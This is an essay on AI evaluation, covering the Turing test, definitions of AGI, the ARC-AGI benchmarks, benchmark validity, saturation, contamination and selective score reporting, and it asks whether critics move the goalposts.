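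Turing's forecast was much easier to fulfil. Even without the persona, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 only 64% of the time overall. ELIZA came within three percentage points of fulfilling the forecast among online participants. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced a historic pass on roughly this standard, after a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In that case, enthusiasts made the test easier to pass by treating Turing's forecast as the test itself.

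Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that seeing machines pass "forces us to rethink what it measures". He and Jones still count the result as a pass and base their interpretation on what interrogators did, so this differs from moving the goalposts, though it might sound similar.

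Other researchers have accepted the result and made the test harder. Wellyanto and colleagues gave a language model ten years of one author's private messages and asked it to imitate that author in chats with friends and colleagues. These judges picked the real author over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. When the model competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, they picked the model in seven of ten rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study is too small to show whether the model can pass.

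### What sceptics of the test had said before

In *The New Yorker* in 2014, the psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed Goostman's success as evidence of how easily people are fooled. He proposed a "comprehension challenge" instead, in which a program would watch an unfamiliar television programme or video and answer questions about it. Marcus responded to the 2025 result in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. He quoted his old article, repeated its criticism and offered to bet that no current system would come close to human performance on a careful version of his challenge. He also cited the AI researchers Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing Turing's test "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence".

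The doubt about human judges is even older. At Stanford in 1965, McCorduck watched a visiting Soviet computer scientist begin to confide his worries about his wife and children to the ELIZA program, even though he knew he was typing to a computer. The philosopher Peter Millican says in Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* that ELIZA showed deceiving people was much easier than anyone had expected, which somewhat undermines the test. Krašovec's claim that denial always comes afterwards is therefore wrong about Turing's test.

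Marcus overstated one point in 2025 when he wrote that ChatGPT without the persona lost to ELIZA. GPT-4o scored about two percentage points lower than ELIZA, a difference well within what chance could produce, and GPT-4.5 without the persona scored 13 points higher than ELIZA.

### Older definitions of general intelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, and it spread in the 2000s as a name for systems with the flexibility of a human mind. Chen and colleagues argue that language models already have general intelligence. They compare a model with an individual person and look for breadth across subjects and real competence in each. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving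 in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had met the first two, and they argued that critics demand more of machines than of people.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has similarly written that some people now set the bar for AGI so high that most humans would fail, which "just shows how much progress has been made". Marcus replies in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that Legg has lowered the bar, and compares this to dropping a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Most people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was only better at it than the average person.

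Older definitions of AGI don't settle whether critics have moved the goalposts, because the definitions set different requirements. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, tell jokes, play office politics and grease a car. A later proposal, the "coffee test", requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A chatbot could pass Turing's test without meeting any of these requirements, and someone who has always used the charter's definition can deny that AGI has arrived without changing their standard.

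OpenAI's definition also has financial consequences, because some of Microsoft's rights to the company's technology last until OpenAI reaches AGI. Béchard reports that in October 2025 the companies agreed to have an independent panel verify any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI, and asks how the panel would decide.

Chen and colleagues do not require autonomy or a body for general intelligence. They note that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Philosophers responded in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the article by Chen and colleagues defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses the tasks that involve movement as an anthropocentric requirement.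 *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises the article for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they meant the same thing. These objections amount to accusing Chen and colleagues of changing the definition to include machines, when they fault sceptics for changing it to exclude them.

Tim Maudlin gave a different objection on the same page. He argued that a large enough table of stored replies could in principle produce any conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. Like Jefferson, he would not accept output alone as sufficient.

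### The open mathematical problems solved in 2026

During 2026 AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. What this shows depends on what people had said such a success would mean.

Some critics had called language models "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Johnson describes a version of this claim that predicts such models must fail on truly new problems. That prediction was wrong, because models have proved open problems, which had no known solution to copy. Someone who made the prediction might now reply that the proofs only recombine known ideas. But most human proofs also build on known ideas, and the reply would move the goalposts because the original claim was that recombination would not be enough.

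The results don't refute the other objections. A proof doesn't show that a system can set its own goals or make coffee, and Maudlin's objection would apply to any output. The results also don't clearly satisfy the third tier that Chen and colleagues described in February. They asked for "revolutionary" breakthroughs but gave no rule for recognising one, so both sides can decide afterwards whether a given proof qualifies.

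### Bets and forecasts with fixed criteria

To make a bet, both sides have to write down the criterion. In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7. He lost a match to IBM's Deep Thought in 1989, so a sceptic who is right about a deadline can still be wrong about what machines will eventually do.

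Recent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The median forecast was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%.

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also published forecasts of whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it 16% or more. Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to perhaps 40%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. They missed the sixth, so they would have failed another criterion Christiano had considered,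 which was solving the hardest problem.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader known as Vitor that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key. That September he announced that he had won, but the system he used would not draw people, so he had substituted robots. He withdrew the claim after readers objected. By mid-2025 a newer model from OpenAI could draw the scenes as written, and he won the bet.

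Written rules also show which demands came before the results. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as at least two of the people. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes and used untrained interrogators. If asked to pay because of their results, Kapor could therefore refuse without changing his position.

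Marcus has put his criteria in writing too. In a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, he listed ten tasks. One of them, watching a new film and following its plot, is much like his 2014 challenge. If AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000.

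## The view that the tests never measured what they claimed

A critic who drops a test after a machine passes it may have learned something about the test. Many researchers think that common AI tests never measured the qualities they were named for, and that replacing them corrects a mistake.

Proponents of this view argue that examiners can rarely observe the quality they care about, so they test something that usually accompanies it. A student who does well in AP Biology, an American exam for secondary-school pupils, can usually also reason about an unfamiliar experiment, because few people can memorise enough to pass without understanding the subject. This link depends on the limits of human memory, so a machine that has read far more than any student may pass with much less reasoning. Its score is genuine, but nobody can infer from it that the machine reasons as well as a student with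 the same score.

*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog post, applies this argument to chess and to GPT-4's AP Biology result. Its author thinks almost anyone would have said five years earlier that the exam required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 apparently passed with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge, which nobody could have known was possible until someone built such a system. The post compares this to self-driving cars, whose developers discovered some problems only once the cars were on the road. For example, nobody the author knew of had expected people to disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

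The argument is weakest on how GPT-4 reached its answers, which the author didn't observe but inferred from the model's failures on other tasks to be shallow reasoning. A shortcut that works on every question anyone asks is also hard to distinguish from the ability itself, so the critic needs to find tasks on which the shortcut fails. Predictions about which tasks those will be can be wrong. The author warned readers not to assume that models would soon manage long, creative work with many revisions, but three years later models were solving open mathematical problems.

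### How benchmark papers define what they measure

In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues made this complaint about benchmarking as a whole in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They objected to treating a few popular datasets as measures of general progress in vision or language. Their title alludes to a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. A finite dataset can't represent every use of language, just as no museum could contain everything.

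*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a scoring rule that designers treat as representing particular tasks or abilities. The dataset and scoring rule are concrete, but someone has to argue that they represent an ability. Branford and Kraft use mathematical ability as an example. A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare its methods with a person's. The designer has to choose one of these meanings before anyone can check whether a test measures mathematical ability.

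Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often designers do this. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. 29 expert reviewers read these papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

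The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the quality they measured, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, readers couldn't tell from the reported analysis whether one model's lead was larger than chance would produce.

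These figures depend on judgment. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without going through a conference. A paper with no definition may still contain a good test, so Bean and colleagues' finding that designers often fail to justify their claims does not show that the claims are false.

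### Whether tests with different names measure different things

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure the qualities they are supposed to. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by intended quality, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. If the labels are right, benchmarks in the same group should rank the models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups.

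Model rankings agreed about as well between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as within each group. Desai and colleagues then checked, for each pair of benchmarks, whether they could predict a model's individual answers better by giving it a separate ability level for each benchmark than by giving it one level for both. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate levels raised the score by 0.011 when they paired a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when they paired two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a real difference, because separate levels raised the score by 0.062 when they paired tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of refusing harmless ones.

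Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers formed their own cluster.

The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a better reasoner could look less biased than it is.

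The finding about reasoning and knowledge is less damaging. Among children of different ages, height and weight rise together, but a ruler still measures height. Reasoning and knowledge may likewise be distinct abilities that both improve as developers build larger and better-trained models. Desai and colleagues acknowledge not separating out this general improvement. The case against BBQ is stronger because they identify a specific way for a model to get an answer right or wrong that has nothing to do with bias.

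### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, rather than treating skill at one more task as the true sign of intelligence. A developer can produce skill at almost any single task by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at a board game, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent.

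He expressed this as a formula. In simplified form, each task a system learns contributes

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to its intelligence. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over many of them. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula can't be applied directly.

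The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, is his practical substitute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the input is a 3×3 grid with some cells coloured and the others black. The output is a 9×9 grid made up of nine 3×3 blocks, one for each input cell, in the same arrangement. A block contains a copy of the whole input if its cell is coloured, and is all black otherwise.

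Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising one answer helps little with the next. Chollet tried to limit the prior knowledge needed to basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and to limit the role of experience by giving few examples.

But the reported score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which leaves out the bottom half of the formula. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. OpenAI's o3 scored about 80%, but only after training on a huge amount of other data, so it isn't obvious which system would rate higher under Chollet's formula. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the next version, for $0.000035 a puzzle. Their program uses no neural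 network, but they wrote detectors for basic visual concepts into it, which count as priors under Chollet's definition.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or require reading symbols in context. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, with turn-based games that have no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. *Summits and Goalposts*, a blog post from the spring of 2026, gives early scores for the first and third versions. More recent results appear in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

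| Version | AI scores around launch | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 5% | about 80% (o3, late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | below 10% | 24.03% (competition winner, 2025); 91.25% (competition winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.43% (GPT-5.5); 0.18% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same games. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, it scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. In the other set-up, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading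 model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and long conversations were compressed.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, paying each $115 for a 90-minute session (about $13 per attempted game) plus $5 per completed game. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who finished that level. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels.

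High scores no longer require such expensive runs. Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports a score of 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. The system records confirmed rules and failed guesses in files and consults them as it plays, without training its model on the test games.

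### Whether the new versions move the goalposts

*Summits and Goalposts* uses a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to decide when changing a test is legitimate. Astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth kept adding corrections to fit new observations, without predicting anything new. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, other astronomers kept Newton's theory and calculated where an unseen planet should be, and an observer found Neptune there. On this account, critics may revise a test if the revision leads to new predictions that could fail. According to the post, the ARC series meets this standard.

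The record mostly supports that judgment. All three versions test whether a system can handle unfamiliar tasks after little experience, which is what Chollet proposed in 2019. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. It also predicted that AI systems would need far more moves than people even when they solved a game, but it has since reported that this prediction was wrong for leading models.

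However, ARC Prize designs each version of its benchmark around tasks that people can do and current AI can't. Low scores at launch are therefore guaranteed and don't indicate how far AI is from human ability in general. The time AI takes to catch up is more informative. AI systems took about five years to reach human level on the first version and about one year to approach it on the second. On the third, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline within six months.

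The number of moves in a game also measures only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. GPT-6 Astra learned each game in fewer moves than most people, but it had far more prior training than any person could. People have years of experience with the physical world, which is hard to compare with reading billions of pages. Someone could accept ARC Prize's result and still argue that the model isn't an efficient learner in Chollet's sense, provided they would have said the same before it passed.

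ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better AI. When o3 passed the first version of the ARC test in 2024, Chollet wrote that general intelligence would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Few ordinary people can build AI systems. If a fourth version tests that ability, it may be a useful benchmark, but failing it would not show that a system falls short of Chollet's criterion.

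### Changing the surface of a question

Critics can also look for shortcuts by rewriting a test. If a model has an ability, changes that leave the problem equally hard should barely affect its score. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of them when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so GPT-4 was partly guessing which words were likely.

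School mathematics problems gave similar results. Bean and colleagues note that scores fell significantly when researchers wrote new questions resembling those in the GSM8K benchmark. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K questions into templates and changed the names and numbers, and scores tended to fall. They also added irrelevant details, which lowered scores by as much as 65%. In a problem about how many kiwis a man picked over three days, they added that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

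These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Some people concluded from the experiments that language models can only match surface patterns. That conclusion is no longer tenable, because newer models have proved open problems and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games.

Scores still depend on how evaluators run a test. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis on models released before and after October 2024, and their findings held for both groups. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 percentage points on the same games. In 2024 critics used such gaps to argue that high scores overstated what models could do, but in this case the lower score understated what the model could do.

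### Giving human exams to machines

Human exams have an advantage in a dispute about goalposts, because people with no stake in AI wrote the questions and set the pass mark. They also provide many human scores for comparison. But examiners design them to distinguish between people, so they leave out what every candidate can do. A bar exam doesn't test whether candidates can remember yesterday's meeting with a client, because examiners can safely assume that a person will. An AI system may pass the exam and have no memory of the meeting.

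Exam questions also reflect human limits. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the results don't predict how a model will handle large numbers. Exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, although doing so would be a useful check on a language model.

*The AI Progress Paradox* adds that most exam questions could be given to a new employee in their first five minutes, since they require no knowledge of the surrounding situation. Passing one exam after another may therefore be the same achievement repeated. The post compares this to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which nobody would take as a sign that she could win a cycling race.

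The test results are still informative. A model that passes a medical exam has shown that it can retrieve and apply a great deal of medical knowledge in that format. Drawing conclusions about how well it would treat patients requires checking whether AI systems with higher exam scores also do better with patients. Evidence that doctors with higher scores do better is not enough to show that the same is true of AI systems.

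### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, accepts many of these criticisms. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he lists complaints about gaming, flawed data and poor transfer to the real world, and writes, "All of this is true." But he argues that benchmarks can reliably show which of two systems is better even when the scores mean little on their own.

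His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark that dominated image-recognition research in the 2010s. Systems had to sort photographs into categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers collected new photographs by the original procedure and retested existing models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on their main new test set, so the original scores had not described a fixed level of ability. But models that scored higher on the original test generally scored higher on the new one too. On another version of the new test set, none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place in the ranking.

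Researchers later built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that is about the size of ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A company could therefore have used ImageNet to choose between two designs even if its own images looked quite different.

Hardt thinks this stability weakens for language models because developers train them on different and often secret data. One model may have been trained on tasks like those in the test while another has not. He compares this to choosing between a worse student who prepared well and a better one who didn't. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference in preparation by giving 61 models the same extra training for each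 of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it.

They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Without the extra training, τ averaged 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks put about 76% of those pairs in the same order. With the extra training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

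In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that the choice of training data can distort this method. One model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on which dataset they used to prepare it. They instead trained each model on a single answered question, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it when its response matched the one it gave most often.

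Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. Those versions originally scored 27 percentage points higher on average, but the lead nearly disappeared after equal preparation. Much of what their developers had reported as better reasoning was familiarity with the task. One group, trained on a stronger model's outputs, kept an advantage.

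This method has practical limits. Zhang and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and outsiders usually can't retrain a leading company's model freely. Testing models after equal preparation also measures their potential, but someone who will use a model as sold needs to know how it performs without that preparation. Hardt adds that rankings based on many tasks can be unstable, because adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the best ones.

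Hardt's argument and the validity critics' argument are compatible. If a benchmark labelled "reasoning" ranks models in the same order as one labelled "knowledge", it is a good guide to which model is better, though a poor one to whether any of them reasons. The ranking is often enough for a developer choosing between models. But the dispute over moving goalposts is usually about whether a machine has a quality that people have, and a ranking of machines cannot show that.

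### What critics have to name in advance

After an AI system passes any test, a critic can say that it must have done so without the ability the test was meant to measure. This claim is testable only if the critic describes the system's supposed method before the test and names a task on which that method would fail. For example, someone who says that a model passes law exams by recalling statutes and past answers could predict that it will do much worse on an invented statute, with the full text supplied, than on real law of the same difficulty. They should also say how large a gap they expect, how well qualified lawyers do on the same questions, and what tools and budget the model may use. If the gap doesn't appear, they should give up the claim about recall, though they may still doubt that the model could run a law practice.

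The test set-up also needs to be specified in advance. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, in which ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games. But ARC Prize accepted that the model had cleared the bar in a set-up that preserved its reasoning, and it now reports both results. A critic who had never mentioned the set-up could have used the lower score to deny that anything had changed.

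People who cite a test as evidence of a broad ability have a similar obligation. If a company says an exam result shows legal reasoning, it should name other legal tasks the model will succeed at and let someone else choose the test cases.

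## When a test is beaten, what has been shown?

People who complain of moving goalposts usually take a high score as evidence of an ability, while critics of the tests look for some other cause. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, separate the possible causes with a simple formula for a system's score:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the quality people want to measure, and ξ is a bias that shifts the score in a predictable direction, for instance because the system trained on the test questions. The term ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity, which in this model means how well its questions separate the best current systems. As B falls, noise accounts for more of the difference between two scores.

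A record score can therefore come from mastery (a high q) or from exposure to the test (a high ξ). A tie at the top may only mean that the test has become too coarse (a low B) to show which system is better. A single score can also have several causes, as when a model has mastered most of the questions, seen some of the others in training, and lost marks on the rest because the answer key is wrong.

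Each explanation predicts a different result. A model that has mastered a task should do about as well on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, while one that scored well because of exposure to the test should do worse. If the test is too coarse, models that tie on it should get different scores on a longer or harder one. For these checks, someone has to write new questions and show how difficult they are.

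### A measure of saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how often benchmarks stop separating the best models. They collected tests from 61 reports by large AI developers and from widely cited papers, and kept 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. They leave human performance out of the definition because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

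For each benchmark, they took the scores of the top five models and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

where s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues describe an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high.

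When calculating the standard error, they replaced n, the number of questions, with its square root, which is unusual. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would have had standard errors so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90% on a test of 1,000 questions.

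| Sample size in the formula | Standard error of the gap | R | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| √1,000, or about 32 | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.56 | 0.09 |

The same scores give very high saturation in the first row and low saturation in the other because the first row's calculation uses 32 questions instead of the test's actual 1,000. But even an index of 0.09 doesn't mean that the test separates the models, because the gap of 1.56 standard errors is below the conventional threshold of 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02.

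The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is finished. When Akhtar and colleagues checked it using the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band (out of five).

The formula also leaves out how close the scores are to the ceiling. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models attempted 68 unsolved mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. With the square root of n, these scores give an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation even though 66 of the problems remained unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call such a case stagnation and acknowledge that leaderboard data often isn't enough to distinguish it from saturation.

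By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in an analysis that combined all the factors, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because for the same gap in scores, a test with 16 times as many questions has twice the R and so a lower index.

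Hiding the questions made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the risk of saturation, we would expect about one of those four to be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Akhtar and colleagues reasonably conclude that private test sets are not enough on their own, but their data can't show that secrecy doesn't help.

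Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected held up better than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was one example, but expert design only delayed its saturation. Five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version in the results that accompany OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Contamination and how evaluators detect it

Contamination means that test questions, answers or close variants of them are in a system's training data. It can happen without cheating, because people post benchmarks and discuss the solutions online, where developers collect training data. Benchmark designers can put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training, but this doesn't catch questions that someone has copied without the string.

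Contamination is also a matter of degree. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a spectrum in mathematics. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it combines known results and techniques in a new way, as mathematicians do.

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for signs in a model's answers that it has seen the test. If a model can recite a long question and its answer word for word, it has almost certainly seen them. Failing to recite them proves little, since a model can learn from a text that it can't repeat. Success on a task that omits necessary information is also suspicious. So is giving the same wrong answer as a faulty answer key, because a model that has memorised the key will repeat its errors.

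Evaluators can also compare old questions with new ones. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test but 39.0% on a version built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Exposure to the original questions could explain these drops, but so could harder vulnerabilities in the new version, and OpenAI didn't show that the two sets were equally difficult. The gap between the models was larger on the new version, where GPT-6 Astra scored about seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

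### Selective reporting and training towards a test

A published score can mislead even if the model has never seen the questions. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance shifts each score independently, typically by 1.3 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2 points too high on average. If the developer reports only that score, the model may rank above a rival that is just as good.

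Developers also choose the test conditions. OpenAI says that each of its scores for GPT-6 Astra is the maximum over all effort settings, which control how much computation the model spends on an answer. This is a sensible way to estimate the best the model can do, but the resulting score isn't comparable with a rival's score at one fixed setting. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI omits from its table the lower score that ARC Prize measured in its standard set-up, and mentions the changed settings only in a footnote.

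Two scores on the same benchmark may not come from the same test. In 2025 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and got a very different result from the one OpenAI had announced. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had used a pre-release model and that the set of problems had changed between the two tests. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have run the model with better supporting software or more computation.

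A developer can also train a model on questions that resemble a benchmark's without using the actual ones, much as students practise on past papers. Wang and Heckel's experiments showed that this can account for most of a large lead. New questions in the old format won't reveal this kind of training, because the model has practised the format. Evaluators need to test the same ability in a different format. If the model still does well, the training improved something useful.

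### MMLU

Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, whose questions have been public since 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found the share of invalid questions in widely used benchmarks ranged from 2% in MMLU's mathematics section to 42% in GSM8K.

Suppose 2% of MMLU questions were invalid, each with a wrong answer key. A model that answered every question correctly would score 98%. A model could score higher only by matching wrong keys, which would be a sign of exposure to the answer key or luck. On GSM8K, a model that scored 95% would have to match the stored answer on at least 37 of every 42 invalid questions, so either most of those faults are harmless or the model has been exposed to the answers.

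MMLU has enough questions, about 14,000, that the standard error of the gap between two models scoring near 90% is only about 0.4 points. Adding questions with the same rate of answer-key errors would reduce the standard error further, but the same share of the key would still be wrong.

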